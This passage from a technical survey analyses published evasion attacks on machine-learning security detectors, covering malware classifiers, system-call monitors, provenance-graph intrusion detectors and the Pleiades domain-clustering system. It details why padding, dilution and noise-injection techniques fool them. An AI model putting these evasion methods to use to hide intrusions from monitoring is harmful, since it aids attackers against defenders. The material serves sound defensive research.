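Limits on distance or statistical similarity also restrict the optimiser, but they are not domain rules. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, attacked a neural network that classifies Windows files from 2,381 features. They tested whether altered malware could evade the classifier without setting off monitors that detect shifts in its outputs. They worked entirely on vectors, applying repeated FGSM steps and limiting how far each feature could move on a standardised scale. Some versions of the attack also penalised vectors that differed too much from the original malware.

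With a limit of 0.005, the classifier labelled 3.1% of the altered malware benign. This rate covers all the malware, so it may include files the classifier had missed even before they were altered. With a limit of 0.1, the rate rose to 72.0%. At that limit, one similarity penalty reduced the rate to 52.7%, and a penalty on straight-line distance reduced it to 3.1%.

These figures measure how sensitive the classifier is to changes in its input, and Acharya and Zhang present their feature-space attacks that way. They don't measure how exposed the classifier is to real malware. The result ranges from 3% to 72% depending on choices about distance, and none of those choices is based on what someone can do to a Windows file.

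### What realism adds to a diagnosis

Working out which changes are feasible helps a designer decide which features a detector should rely on. If an attacker can add a feature to any program without side effects, the detector shouldn't treat it as a sign of harmlessness. A feature that always brings suspicious code with it is harder to abuse. If changing a feature would break the attack, that feature is a good candidate for the detector to rely on.

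Pierazzi and colleagues cite a case from PDF malware in which a genetic algorithm evolved malicious documents that evaded two detectors. The presence of font objects strongly affected the verdict, although fonts have nothing to do with whether a document is malicious and an attacker can easily change them. The search was blind, like AIMED's, and the researchers discovered the role of the fonts only after the attack.

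Two more recent attacks on Windows malware detectors differ in how far they go towards an explanation.

#### Adding calls to a recorded sequence

*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) attacked detectors that run a program on an isolated test machine (a sandbox) and record its requests to Windows (API calls). The main target was a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences step by step. The researchers modified malware so that it made extra API calls that had no effect on its work.

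This kind of detector complicates the mapping further because a program may produce a different sequence each time it runs. A single object $z$ can therefore have many vectors, and a change calculated for one run may fail in the next. To address this, the researchers tried calculating the change for the longest of several recorded runs and for several runs at once.

When Digregorio and colleagues altered only the recorded sequences, the attack evaded the detector for 97% to 99% of samples, adding about 30 calls on average. The success rate was usually lower when they modified the malware itself and ran it again. The paper's figure of up to 99% comes from 72 of 73 runs in a subgroup defined by the range of calls available for insertion. Across all such subgroups, the rate was between 57% and 87%, depending on the remedy and on how many calls the attack could add. The modified malware kept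 its original behaviour in 89% of cases. The researchers regard this as a lower bound because some of the differences may be normal variation between runs.

We can't tell from these rates whether the weakness lies in how the detector encodes calls, in the fixed-length windows it reads or in its trained weights. In the same paper, inserting calls at random into the recorded sequences of one malware collection let 27% of samples evade the detector when the sequence could grow by at most 20%, and 70% of samples when it could grow by up to 70%. Much of the evasion may therefore come from the volume of added calls, although a designer would need further tests to find out why.

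#### Adding functions to a call graph

*PhantomCall* (2026) provides more of those tests. It targets the function call graph, in which each node is a function in the program and each edge is a call from one function to another. The attack adds dummy functions that run but do nothing. It has access only to the detector's score, and it picks where to edit at random because no ranking rule the researchers tried was consistently better.

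They tested three detectors: MalConv; MalGraph, which combines the call graph with the control flow inside each function; and SAFE+GNN, which uses only the call graph. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 0.1% or 1% of benign files, the best version of the attack evaded each detector for 85% to 100% of the malware samples. In sandbox tests, 86% to 97% of the evading samples they checked behaved like the originals. When samples modified to evade MalConv or MalGraph failed to do so, a common cause was that the malware relied on data at a fixed position in its own file, and inserting new code had moved that data.

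This attack is realistic, but its success alone doesn't explain why it works. The explanation came from an ablation that removed the dummy functions but kept the same rearrangement of existing calls. Evasion of SAFE+GNN at the 0.1% setting fell from 97.4% to 0.9%, while evasion of MalConv, which doesn't use the graph, barely changed.

The researchers trace the weakness to a step in SAFE+GNN that averages the embeddings of all functions. If a program has $n$ functions with average embedding $\bar{h}$, and the attacker adds $k$ dummies with average embedding $\bar{d}$, the detector sees roughly

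$$\frac{n\bar{h} + k\bar{d}}{n + k}$$

In a program with 1,000 functions, adding 3,000 dummies reduces the original code's weight to a quarter, ignoring the dummies' smaller effect on the embeddings of the functions that call them. This is the same kind of dilution as in the constructed example of the 5% rule. The measurements fit this account. At the 1% setting, evasion rose from 3.8% with one to three dummies per edited call to 84.2% with 2,500 to 3,500.

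*PhantomCall* therefore draws a lesson about design, but this required a controlled comparison and knowledge of the detector's architecture. The paper also includes a defence, which targets the attack's traces and not the averaging. A rule that looks for added code in which no function calls another caught 99.9% of the modified files and flagged only 0.1% of benign ones. When the researchers linked the dummies to each other, the rule caught only 10.5% of the modified files, but evasion of SAFE+GNN at the 1% setting also fell, from 85.0% to 50.7%.

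Retraining on 300 of the modified files and 300 benign ones reduced evasion of SAFE+GNN from 85.0% to 26.3%, but evasion of the other two detectors stayed above 80%. Retraining can use more information here than in the constructed example, because an average of embeddings holds far more than one number for the share of unfamiliar substructures. The retrained model may have learned to recognise these particular dummies, since its averaging step is unchanged. The researchers suggest that a detector that gives more weight to relevant functions might resist dilution better, but none of their three targets was built to test that idea.

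## Which design flaws did attacks on provenance-graph detectors expose?

Hiding an attack among harmless activity is a much older idea than the dummy functions in *PhantomCall*. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) used it against detectors that monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. This "mimicry attack" succeeded because of how the detector represented normal behaviour.

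### Padding a sequence of system calls

The tested detector, pH, records the sequences of six consecutive system calls that a program makes in normal use. If the program later makes sequences that are not in the record, pH slows it down, and the delay grows with the number of unrecorded sequences.

The record holds only the names of the calls. It omits their arguments, so opening a harmless library looks the same as opening the password file. It also omits their results, so a call that fails and does nothing looks the same as one that succeeds. An attacker can therefore use almost any call as filler and insert it between the steps of an attack until every run of six calls matches the record.

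Wagner and Soto stated exactly when this works. Let $A$ be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm. Let $M$ be the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal, with any amount of filler between the steps. An undetected attack exists if and only if

$$A \cap M \neq \emptyset$$

Because the detector evaluates each call using only the previous five, one finite-state machine can describe $A$ and another can describe $M$. A standard algorithm then either finds a sequence in both sets or shows that none exists. In the experiments, this took less than a second.

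The first search found no undetected sequence, even with filler, because the chosen exploit used three calls that no chain of recorded runs could reach. The researchers rewrote the exploit to do similar harm without those calls, and their program then found an undetected sequence of more than 100 calls, of which only eight belong to the attack. Every run of six calls in that sequence matches the record, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have caught it either. The failed search also identified which calls had protected the server program from the original exploit.

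Wagner and Soto tested one exploit against one program and one detector. They checked the attack sequence with a related, stricter detector instead of running the finished attack on a protected machine. They considered this enough to establish a risk but not to measure its size. Based on their analysis, they advised designers to record arguments and error codes, and to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible.

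### Why provenance graphs seemed harder to fool

*UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) attributed mimicry attacks to missing context, since a short run of system calls doesn't show what led up to it. A provenance graph keeps that context, even for events far apart in time. This matters most for advanced persistent threats, in which intruders act slowly over a long period and may hope that the detector will eventually lose its record of the break-in. But Han and colleagues argued that attackers "cannot break the information flow dependencies" that their own attack needs.

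The detectors also need malicious activity to stand out from normal activity. *Fast Memory-efficient Anomaly Detection in Streaming Heterogeneous Graphs* (Manzoor, Momeni and colleagues, 2016), which introduced StreamSpot, states this as a working assumption.

Goyal and colleagues examined whether these advantages survive when a detector turns the graph into a vector. They surveyed eight detectors and attacked five: StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, Pagoda and a graph autoencoder they built themselves. In their threat model, the intruder already controls a process on the machine and may only add activity, which must connect to the part of the graph the intruder controls. The original attack stays unchanged. The intruder doesn't tamper with the logs, so the graph remains an accurate record of events.

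### Limited depth hides where activity came from

In the scheme $F(E(N(G))) \geq \alpha$ described earlier, the shared flaw is in $N$, the function that cuts the graph into substructures. Each substructure extends only a limited number of steps from its starting point. The limit was one step for StreamSpot, three for Unicorn and ten for ProvDetector in the configurations that Goyal and colleagues tested. Some limit is hard to avoid because even normal runs of the same machine produce slightly different graphs, so very large substructures would rarely match.

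Unicorn, for example, gives every node a label, such as "process" or "file", and then updates each label by combining it with the labels of the incoming edges and of the nodes they come from. After three rounds, a node's label describes its ancestors up to three steps back. If the nearest malicious ancestor is four steps back, the label is the same as it would be on an uncompromised machine.

An intruder can exploit this by starting a chain of new processes from the compromised one until the chain is longer than the depth limit. Ordinary activity at the end of the chain then produces ordinary substructures. The graph still contains the information-flow dependencies, as Han and colleagues argued it would, but the substructures at the end of the chain do not. Goyal and colleagues knew of no provenance-graph detector in the literature that avoided this problem.

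Limited depth gives the intruder plenty of convincing filler, but the attack's own substructures are still there. Whether the filler hides them depends on the encoding $E$, where the researchers found three flaws.

### Equal weighting in StreamSpot

StreamSpot, as described earlier, adds up its hashed substructures and keeps only the signs. If substructure $s_i$ occurs $z_i$ times and $h_l(s_i)$ is its hash value for entry $l$, either $+1$ or $-1$, that entry of the final vector is

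$$x_l = \mathrm{sign}(y_l), \qquad y_l = \sum_i z_i\, h_l(s_i)$$

Every occurrence has the same weight, whether it is malicious or not. Suppose that the attack graph contributes $y_l^{\text{att}}$ to this sum and that the intruder adds $m$ copies of a batch of benign activity, each contributing $y_l^{\text{ben}}$. The sum becomes $y_l^{\text{att}} + m\,y_l^{\text{ben}}$, and its sign matches that of the benign batch once

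$$m > \frac{|y_l^{\text{att}}|}{|y_l^{\text{ben}}|}$$

In a hypothetical example, the attack contributes −40 to one entry and each copy of a benign batch contributes +3. Thirteen copies bring the sum to −1, and a fourteenth brings it to +2, changing the entry's sign. With enough copies, every entry where the batch's contribution is nonzero takes the sign of that contribution. The sum still includes the attack's substructures, but the signs no longer reveal them.

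Goyal and colleagues also predict that some set of additions can move an attack graph to any position in the vector space. They did not test this stronger claim, and evasion doesn't require it to be true.

StreamSpot has another weakness in common with pH, which ignored system-call arguments. StreamSpot's substructures contain the types of nodes and edges but not the names of files or programs, so reading one file looks the same as reading any other. Both omissions make normal activity easier to imitate.

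### Normalised counts in Unicorn

A provenance graph keeps growing as long as the machine runs. To compare graphs of different sizes, Unicorn normalises its histogram and uses each substructure's share of the total. This creates the same flaw as the 5% rule in the constructed example, because padding shrinks the malicious share.

Unicorn compares histograms with a version of Jaccard similarity. In its standard form for normalised histograms $p$ and $q$, this is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones:

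$$J(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i \min(p_i,q_i)}{\sum_i \max(p_i,q_i)}$$

If a share $\varepsilon$ of the graph's substructures is malicious, none of the malicious ones occurs in the benign histogram $q$, and the rest are distributed exactly as in $q$, the similarity is $(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$. That is 0.67 when a fifth of the substructures are malicious, 0.90 at 5% and 0.98 at 1%.

The choice of filler matters more here than the quantity alone. If the intruder repeated one benign substructure thousands of times, the malicious share would shrink, but the histogram would not resemble $q$. Goyal and colleagues therefore added substructures in the proportions found in benign graphs. Because Unicorn also checks how a graph changes over time, they matched those proportions in each batch of new edges that contained part of the attack.

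### Selecting the rarest paths in ProvDetector

ProvDetector extracts paths of up to ten steps from the graph, whereas StreamSpot and Unicorn encode the whole graph. It scores each path for regularity, based mainly on how often the path's events occur. It then converts only the 20 least regular paths into vectors and compares these with clusters learned from benign graphs. In the recommended configuration, it raises an alarm only if at least three paths fit no cluster.

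ProvDetector judges abnormality twice, by different standards. The first stage looks for rare events and discards common activity, which seems a good defence against dilution because ordinary filler never reaches the classifier. The second stage looks for vectors far from the benign clusters. A rare path can therefore pass the second stage as normal if it turns up often enough among the rarest paths in the training data to form its own cluster.

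In both datasets they used, Goyal and colleagues found a benign path that was rarer than every path in the attack. Copies of this path displace the attack's paths from the 20 places. Eighteen copies are enough, because they leave at most two places for the attack and an alarm needs three. Even if the second stage can recognise the attack's paths, it receives too few of them to raise an alarm.

### Averages in Pagoda and the graph autoencoder

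Pagoda gives each event in a path a score of 1 if the event is missing from its record of normal activity and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores along the path. A hypothetical path of four events, two of them unknown, scores 0.5. If the intruder adds 16 known events, the score falls to 0.1. Pagoda also scores the whole graph by adding up the path scores, weighted by each path's relative length, so long benign paths reduce the influence of short malicious ones.

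The graph autoencoder converts each node into a vector and represents the graph by the average of these vectors. Nodes with normal-looking ancestors pull this average towards that of a benign graph. *PhantomCall* later found the same dilution in a malware detector that averages function embeddings.

### How much activity the attacks needed

Goyal and colleagues used two public datasets. The first, created for StreamSpot, contains 100 recordings of one attack through a web browser and 100 of each of five harmless activities. They trained the detectors on only one of the harmless activities, browsing a news site, to give them a narrow definition of normal. The second comes from an exercise run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which professional testers attacked a small network. It is more realistic because the attack takes place alongside other activity, but the researchers used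 only one intrusion from it.

All 100 recorded attacks in the StreamSpot dataset evaded all five detectors. The DARPA intrusion evaded StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, the three detectors for which the paper gives results on that data. The table shows roughly how many edges, or system events, the intruder had to add, and gives that number as a percentage of an average benign graph in brackets.

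| Detector | StreamSpot data | DARPA data |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 300,000 (about 100%) | 80,000 (about 1.6%) |
| Unicorn | 40,000 (13.6%) | 80,000 (about 1.6%) |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 (3%) | 10,000 (0.2%) |

The paper's figures for StreamSpot on its own dataset are inconsistent. According to one passage, some attacks evaded detection after 250,000 added edges and all of them did after 300,000. According to another, 350,000 were needed. About 125,000 were enough in the comparison with reinforcement learning, where StreamSpot was easier to evade because its training data covered all five harmless activities.

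A simple event counter would not catch the hundreds of thousands of extra events, because they mostly brought the attack graphs up to normal size. The original attack graphs averaged only 28,000 edges, compared with 295,000 for benign graphs.

The number of edges an attack needs depends on the attacker's method as well as the detector. The 300,000 edges listed for StreamSpot in the first column make it appear much harder to evade than the more sophisticated Unicorn. Goyal and colleagues at first suspected that StreamSpot's developers had tuned it to this dataset, but then they evaded it with only 40,000 edges by using the attack designed for Unicorn. The original attack on StreamSpot was less efficient because it copied benign activity in chronological order instead of matching its proportions. A defender who treated 300,000 edges as StreamSpot's safety margin would have overestimated it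 more than sevenfold.

The Unicorn result also suggests that evasion does not require extreme dilution. With 40,000 edges added to an average attack graph, the original edges still made up about two-fifths of the total. Either much of the attack's own activity already looked normal, or Unicorn's boundary around normal behaviour was loose.

Evading ProvDetector takes almost the same amount of work on both datasets because the intruder has to fill 18 places with paths of limited length, regardless of the size of the graph. The extra 1,000 edges in the DARPA data created a suitable point for attaching the benign path. Goyal and colleagues predict that the work would stay constant even for graphs covering months or years of activity. Evading StreamSpot and Unicorn requires more filler when the malicious part is larger. Selecting a small sample makes ProvDetector efficient but also limits how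 much work an attacker has to do.

### Which attacks carried over

A 100% success rate is weak evidence for a particular explanation of the flaw, since almost any explanation would fit it. Tests in which the explanation predicts that the attack will fail are more informative. Goyal and colleagues ran each attack on the other detectors, using the DARPA data and the number of edges at which the attack had first evaded its intended target.

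The attack on equal weighting evaded StreamSpot but not Unicorn or ProvDetector. The attack on normalised counts evaded Unicorn and StreamSpot but not ProvDetector, and the attack on path selection evaded only ProvDetector. The first two attacks each added 80,000 edges, but only the second, which matched the benign proportions, evaded Unicorn. This fits the researchers' account of the two encodings.

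They also combined attacks to evade all three detectors at once. Matching the benign proportions first and then adding the rare paths failed, because the rare paths introduced unexpected substructures that StreamSpot and Unicorn detected. The reverse order worked because matching the proportions hid the traces of the rare paths. The results of the individual attacks gave no reason to expect that order would matter. However, these tests used a single intrusion, and an attack that failed might have succeeded if more of it had been used.

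The analysis also leads to predictions about detectors the researchers did not test. FRAPpuccino and PIDAS weight events equally within the window they inspect, so the attack on StreamSpot should work on them. P-Gaussian averages over all paths, so it should be vulnerable to dilution.

### Wrong settings and a live machine

If the flaws are in the designs, an attack built for one configuration should also work on others. Goyal and colleagues changed one setting in each of three detectors and reran the original evading graphs without adapting them. They report 100% evasion in every case except one, where it was 86%.

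Three of these results are weak evidence of evasion because the detectors, at the settings tested, already missed most of the unmodified attacks. ProvDetector caught none of them with a path length of four and 21% with a length of six. Unicorn caught 29% with its largest sketch, the fixed-size summary of its histogram. Nine tests remain after excluding these three and those in which the attacker had assumed the detector's settings correctly. The attacks evaded detection completely in eight of the nine.

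The exception was ProvDetector with paths of up to 20 steps instead of ten, which partly recovered. Longer paths should preserve more of the link between added activity and its malicious origin, so this result fits the limited-depth explanation. But it comes from only one setting, which also raised the share of benign graphs wrongly flagged from zero to 8%.

The researchers then carried out an attack on virtual machines. They trained the detectors on the activity of a user visiting two websites. After taking control of a process through the browser, the simulated attacker ran a script that visited legitimate websites before continuing the attack. This avoids much of the inverse feature-mapping problem because visiting the websites makes the machine generate thousands of low-level events that the attacker would otherwise have to reproduce one by one. These events match benign activity only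 approximately, which is enough for dilution.

An attacker who could read the logs, and so knew which sites the user had visited, evaded StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector. A second attacker, who knew only that the browser was running, visited other popular sites. None of the three detectors raised an alarm, but some of this attacker's visits appeared among the 20 paths ProvDetector ranked most unusual. An analyst who looked at those paths would have found harmless page loads and nothing from the attack itself.

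### How far the results reach

The main experiments assume the attacker can read the logs used to train the detector. Goyal and colleagues consider this realistic for an intruder with high privileges, and the second live attacker showed that such access isn't always necessary. But the live test involved only one browser and a training set of two websites. A busy server with more varied activity might be harder to imitate, or its boundaries of normal behavior might be looser and easier to get inside.

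Each dataset also contributes only one attack scenario. The 100 graphs in the StreamSpot data are repetitions of the same attack, so the 100% rate doesn't measure how the method would perform on 100 different intrusions.

The researchers used the public code for StreamSpot and Unicorn but built three other detectors. ProvDetector is closed-source, so they rebuilt it from its description with help from its developers. They also rebuilt Pagoda, whose original code depends on system tools last updated in 2010. The autoencoder is their own variation on SIGL, a closed-source detector for malicious software installations, so the autoencoder's failure is not direct evidence about SIGL.

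Later researchers have tested new detectors against the published attacks. *ProvAgent* (2026), which checks whether a process's behavior fits its identity, reports stable detection. The detector in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), which judges individual nodes and edges, lost little accuracy, but that test added only 1,000 to 5,000 edges, far fewer than attackers needed to evade StreamSpot or Unicorn.

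### Are rare events malicious?

In *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions*, Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2023) targeted a different assumption, that rare events are the most likely to be malicious. Their system, ProvNinja, replaces the rare events in an attack with common ones that lead to the same result, whereas Goyal and colleagues had left the attack in place and surrounded it with other activity.

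They define the regularity of an event by how often a program does one thing compared with everything else of the same kind that it does. If program $u$ has relation $r$ to an object $v$, such as starting it or reading it, the regularity is

$$R(u,v,r) = \frac{\mathrm{Freq}(u,v,r)}{\mathrm{Freq}(u,*,r)}$$

If a mail program has started 1,000 processes and two of them were a scripting tool, starting that tool has a regularity of 0.002, which makes it conspicuous. ProvNinja searches for a chain of intermediate programs that ends at the same tool and in which every link has a regularity above a chosen minimum (0.03 in the experiments). Each link looks familiar, though the whole chain may never occur on a healthy machine.

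Such a chain is enough to evade a detector that examines paths separately, but a detector that examines the whole graph can still detect that the intermediate programs do nothing except start the next one. ProvNinja therefore adds the file and network activity that each program usually generates.

The researchers collected benign data from 86 volunteers' computers over 13 months. They tested ProvDetector and SIGL, which use paths, and two graph neural networks, one that used only the graph's structure and one that also used names and addresses. The attacks were two staged intrusions and a collection of fileless malware, which hides its activity inside legitimate system programs. They also ran the two intrusions against ShadeWatcher, a detector that classifies individual interactions. The attacker could query the detector but had to estimate what was common from the public DARPA data.

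As a control, the researchers replaced the same conspicuous events with randomly chosen programs. The table shows the average share of malicious graphs each group of detectors caught.

| Detectors | Original attack | Random replacements | Common replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProvDetector and SIGL | 91% | 95% | 34% |
| Graph neural networks | 90% | 85% | 44% |
| ShadeWatcher | 94% | 97% | 42% |

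Randomly replacing the same events had little effect and sometimes made the attack easier to detect, so evasion depends on what the attacker substitutes. This is good evidence that the detectors rely on rarity and that several architectures share this weakness.

It is less clear whether using names and addresses makes a detector more fragile. In the results for each scenario, the neural network that used them caught more of the original attacks than the structure-only network but fewer of the modified ones. In a later comparison in the same paper, it did better than the structure-only network on the modified attacks.

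The attacks' success also depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge. An attacker with full access to the detector and its data reduced the average detection rate to 34%, and one who could only query the detector reduced it to 41%. An attacker who could not query it and relied entirely on public data reduced the rate only to 71%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this weaker result to differences between the public data and the volunteers' computers, which caused many attacks that worked on the attacker's own model to fail on the real one. The reliance on rarity is a general flaw, but exploiting it requires knowing what is common on the target.

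Most of the modified intrusions were also impractical on a real machine. Of the 211 variants the researchers generated for the two intrusions, only 22 passed their filters for practical problems such as missing programs, insufficient privileges and visible disruption to the user. The detection rates for the intrusions come from the unfiltered variants, so they show how the detectors respond to familiar-looking events but don't measure how often a usable attack would get through.

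In their conference slides, Mukherjee and colleagues criticise the earlier attacks for requiring more than 15,000 added events and knowledge of the detector's architecture. ProvNinja added fewer than 150 events per attack on average. The 15,000 figure doesn't apply to the attack on ProvDetector, which needed 9,000 or 10,000 edges. The criticism about architecture is largely fair, since each of the earlier attacks failed on at least one detector with a different encoding. But that selectivity also allowed Goyal and colleagues to trace each detector's failure to a particular encoding step. ProvNinja works on all five of its targets without a separate analysis of each, but it reveals less about where in the pipeline they fail.

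ProvNinja makes each event more plausible given the one before it, without checking whether the whole sequence makes sense. Mukherjee and colleagues expect that a detector able to follow longer chains of cause and effect could recognise the result as abnormal, but they leave training such a detector to future work.

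## Which design flaws did attacks on a detector that clusters network queries expose?

A provenance graph describes one machine, so an intruder who controls that machine can see much of the data the detector uses. Pleiades, which detects infected computers across a whole network, builds its graph from the traffic of hundreds of thousands of machines. An attacker controls only a few of them and usually knows nothing about the rest.

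### How Pleiades works

*From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) presents Pleiades, a system designed to find malware that generates domain names. Infected machines must contact a server run by the attacker, and a defender who knows the server's domain name can block it. Some malware therefore computes a long list of random-looking names and tries them until one leads to the server. Most of these names don't exist, so most lookups fail. Machines infected with the same malware tend to look up many of the same names, whereas two people rarely mistype a domain name in the same way on the same day.

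Pleiades collects the failed lookups and builds a graph that links each host (machine) to the names it looked up. It then clusters names that the same hosts looked up. A classifier examines the spelling of the names in each cluster and either matches the cluster to a known malware family or reports a new one. In 15 months at a large North American internet provider, Pleiades found 12 name-generating algorithms, half of them previously unreported.

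The clustering step starts from a matrix $M$ with a row for each host and a column for each name. The entry $M_{ij}$ is zero if host $i$ never looked up name $j$, and a positive weight if it did. The product $S = M^{T}M$ measures how similar any two names are:

$$S_{jl} = \sum_i M_{ij} M_{il}$$

This sum is large when many of the same hosts looked up both names. Pleiades computes the first $k$ eigenvectors of $S$, which give each name $k$ coordinates, and groups names whose coordinates lie close together. This method is called spectral clustering, and $k$ is its rank, which Antonakakis and colleagues set to 15.

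### Features that depend on everyone's traffic

In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) attacked a simplified reimplementation of Pleiades. They distinguished between local features, which a detector can compute from one object, and global features, which require information about all the objects. The length of a domain name is a local feature. The name's coordinates in Pleiades are global, because the eigenvectors depend on every host's lookups.

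Global features block a direct gradient attack in two ways. First, PGD needs the current feature vector and the gradient at that point, and an attacker who can't see the other hosts' traffic can compute neither. An Android app's developer, by contrast, can always extract its features locally. Second, even an attacker who knows which coordinates would evade detection can't set them directly. The attacker can only make infected machines look up more or fewer names, and each change can also shift the coordinates of other names.

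Chen and colleagues instead looked for assumptions that graph clustering makes about its data and designed one attack to violate each. Both attacks are detector-specific in the sense used here because they derive from the design of a family of detectors, although Chen and colleagues call them "generic attacks on graphs" and Goyal and colleagues later used one as a "domain-general" comparison.

### Filling a cluster with noise

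Pleiades assumes that names looked up by the same hosts have the same origin. Targeted noise injection violates this assumption by making each infected host look up unrelated names in the same pattern as the real ones.

Take three infected hosts and two malware names, $d_1$ and $d_2$. Hosts 1 and 2 look up $d_1$, and hosts 2 and 3 look up $d_2$. The attacker invents two harmless-looking names, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and copies every edge:

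| | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Host 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Host 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The columns for $d_1$ and $n_1$ are now identical. Pleiades gives a host's lookups less weight the more names it looks up, but all of a host's lookups get the same weight, so the columns stay identical. If nobody else looks up either name, the two names also have identical rows in $S$. For any eigenvector $u$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$,

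$$\lambda u_{d_1} = \sum_l S_{d_1 l}\,u_l = \sum_l S_{n_1 l}\,u_l = \lambda u_{n_1}$$

so the two names have the same coordinate whenever $\lambda$ is not zero. This is true whatever the other machines on the network do. The attacker can't compute the coordinates but can make sure that the real name and the fake one share them. At least half of the resulting cluster consists of noise, and the classifier, which looks only at spelling, no longer recognises the malware family.

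Antonakakis and colleagues foresaw that malware might look up decoy names, but they expected names from a second, unrelated algorithm to do little harm because they would probably end up in a different cluster. That expectation fails when an attacker copies the edges, at least for the clustering based on hosts.

### What the attackers knew

Chen and colleagues tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. The defender's data came from 12 days of traffic at a large telecommunications company in December 2016.

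| Attacker's knowledge | Data on lookups |
|---|---|
| Minimal | the attacker's own infected machines, plus public threat information |
| Moderate | also a university network with 8,782 hosts and 210,000 failed names |
| Perfect | also the defender's data, averaging 262,000 hosts and 1.8 million failed names a day |

"Minimal knowledge" refers only to how much of the graph the attacker can see. Even this attacker knows the detector's features, algorithms and settings, and can test names on the classifier or a close copy of it.

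The researchers also replaced spectral clustering with community discovery and node2vec. Community discovery starts with every node in its own group and merges groups as long as this makes the links denser within groups than between them. Node2vec takes random walks through the graph and gives similar coordinates to nodes that have similar neighbours on those walks.

### Results of the noise attack

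The researchers added one fake name for each real one, using minimal knowledge. The table shows the share of malware clusters that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Clustering method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering | 99.6% | 0% |
| Community discovery | 80% | 2% |
| node2vec | 89% | 0.8% |

The paper's headline result is that the attack made 84% of clusters too noisy to be useful, meaning that under spectral clustering the classifier gave their true malware family a probability of zero. It also mislabelled the other 16%, though with less certainty. Adding two fake names for each real one raised the share of zero-probability clusters only to 87%.

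Knowing more about the network didn't make the attack stronger. The median probability for the true family was 10% with perfect knowledge, compared with 0% with minimal knowledge. This fits the argument from identical columns, which doesn't depend on the rest of the graph. The difference probably comes from the choice of fake names, since the better-informed attackers took existing names from network data instead of inventing them.

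The extra lookups made most infected machines little more noticeable. About 91% of them already looked up more names that failed to resolve than 95% of all hosts did, and the attack hardly changed their rank. The other roughly 9% rose from the 70th percentile to the 89th on average. A rule that flagged the top 5% of hosts would catch most of the infected machines with or without the attack, but it would also flag about 13,000 hosts a day on this network.

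To defend against the attack, Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier on noisy clusters from spectral clustering. Its accuracy on noisy clusters rose from 2% to 98% with community discovery and from 0.8% to 98% with node2vec. When they doubled the noise without retraining again, the classifier mislabelled 7.3% of clusters on average. According to the paper's introduction, simple defences left only 0.2% of clusters too noisy, but the detailed results don't show how the researchers arrived at this figure.

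Retraining worked here, unlike in the constructed example of the 5% rule, because the noise doesn't remove the malware's names from the cluster. A classifier trained on similar mixtures can still recognize the family. Retraining raised the false-alarm rate, for example from 0.32% to about 1.6% for the Pykspa family. Chen and colleagues warn that the classifier learns to handle only the kinds of noise it was trained on, and that the clustering step remains as easy to pollute as before.

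The original Pleiades might have resisted the attack better because it also clustered names by spelling, in groups of ten, and kept only sets of names on which both clusterings agreed. This step could have removed fake names that were spelled differently, unless the malware mixed them into the same groups of ten as the real names. Chen and colleagues don't list this cross-check among the steps of their reimplementation, so their experiment shows a flaw in clustering by shared hosts but not how much that flaw would have affected the full system.

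### Hiding in small groups

The second attack, which Chen and colleagues call the small-community attack, violates the assumption that a malware family forms a group large enough to stand out. The attacker has the infected machines look up fewer names, or has fewer machines look up each name, until the clustering splits the group or merges it with unrelated names.

Spectral clustering is vulnerable because it keeps only the $k$ strongest patterns in the matrix. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue of $S$. In a matrix of ones and zeros, a separate group of $a$ hosts that all look up the same $b$ names produces a single pattern with strength

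$$\sigma = \sqrt{ab}$$

If this value is below the $k$-th largest in the whole matrix, spectral clustering discards the pattern and gives every name in the group coordinates of zero. Names in all the other separate groups below the cut-off also get coordinates of zero, so they all end up at the same point. Security analysts call the resulting cluster the "death star". In the telecommunications data, it contained tens of thousands of names that the classifier couldn't sort.

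Suppose that the 35th-largest value in a network is 50 and the 200th-largest is 20. Ten hosts that look up 618 names have a value of 79, which is above both cut-offs. If the attacker reduces the list to 60 names, the value falls to 24, so the group disappears if the detector keeps only the 35 largest values, but not if it keeps 200. With 30 names, the value is 17 and the group disappears in both cases. Pleiades weights the lookups, so the formula doesn't give its actual cut-off, but Pleiades discards weaker patterns in the same way.

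*Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) had already described this cut-off in other detectors of the same kind, along with attacks small enough to stay below it. It added a separate method to find those attacks.

### Changing the rank

Chen and colleagues tested the small-community attack on one group from the Suppobox malware family, with 10 infected hosts and 618 names. They varied how many names to keep, in steps of about 20, and how many hosts would look up each one. At rank 35, about 75% of the combinations they tried evaded detection. This is therefore the chance that an attacker with minimal knowledge would evade detection by picking a combination at random, not the share of malware clusters that escaped.

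An attacker with perfect knowledge can choose a combination that works. For an attacker with moderate knowledge, every combination that worked on the university network also worked on the telecommunications company's much larger network. Small groups are harder to represent in a large network, so an attacker who practises on a smaller network tends to overestimate how much they must sacrifice.

The researchers measured that sacrifice by density, the number of lookups as a share of the maximum possible among the original hosts and names. The Suppobox group's density was originally 0.48. The table shows the highest density at which the group could still join the death star, and the resulting loss.

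| Rank | Highest density that evades | Minimum loss of density |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

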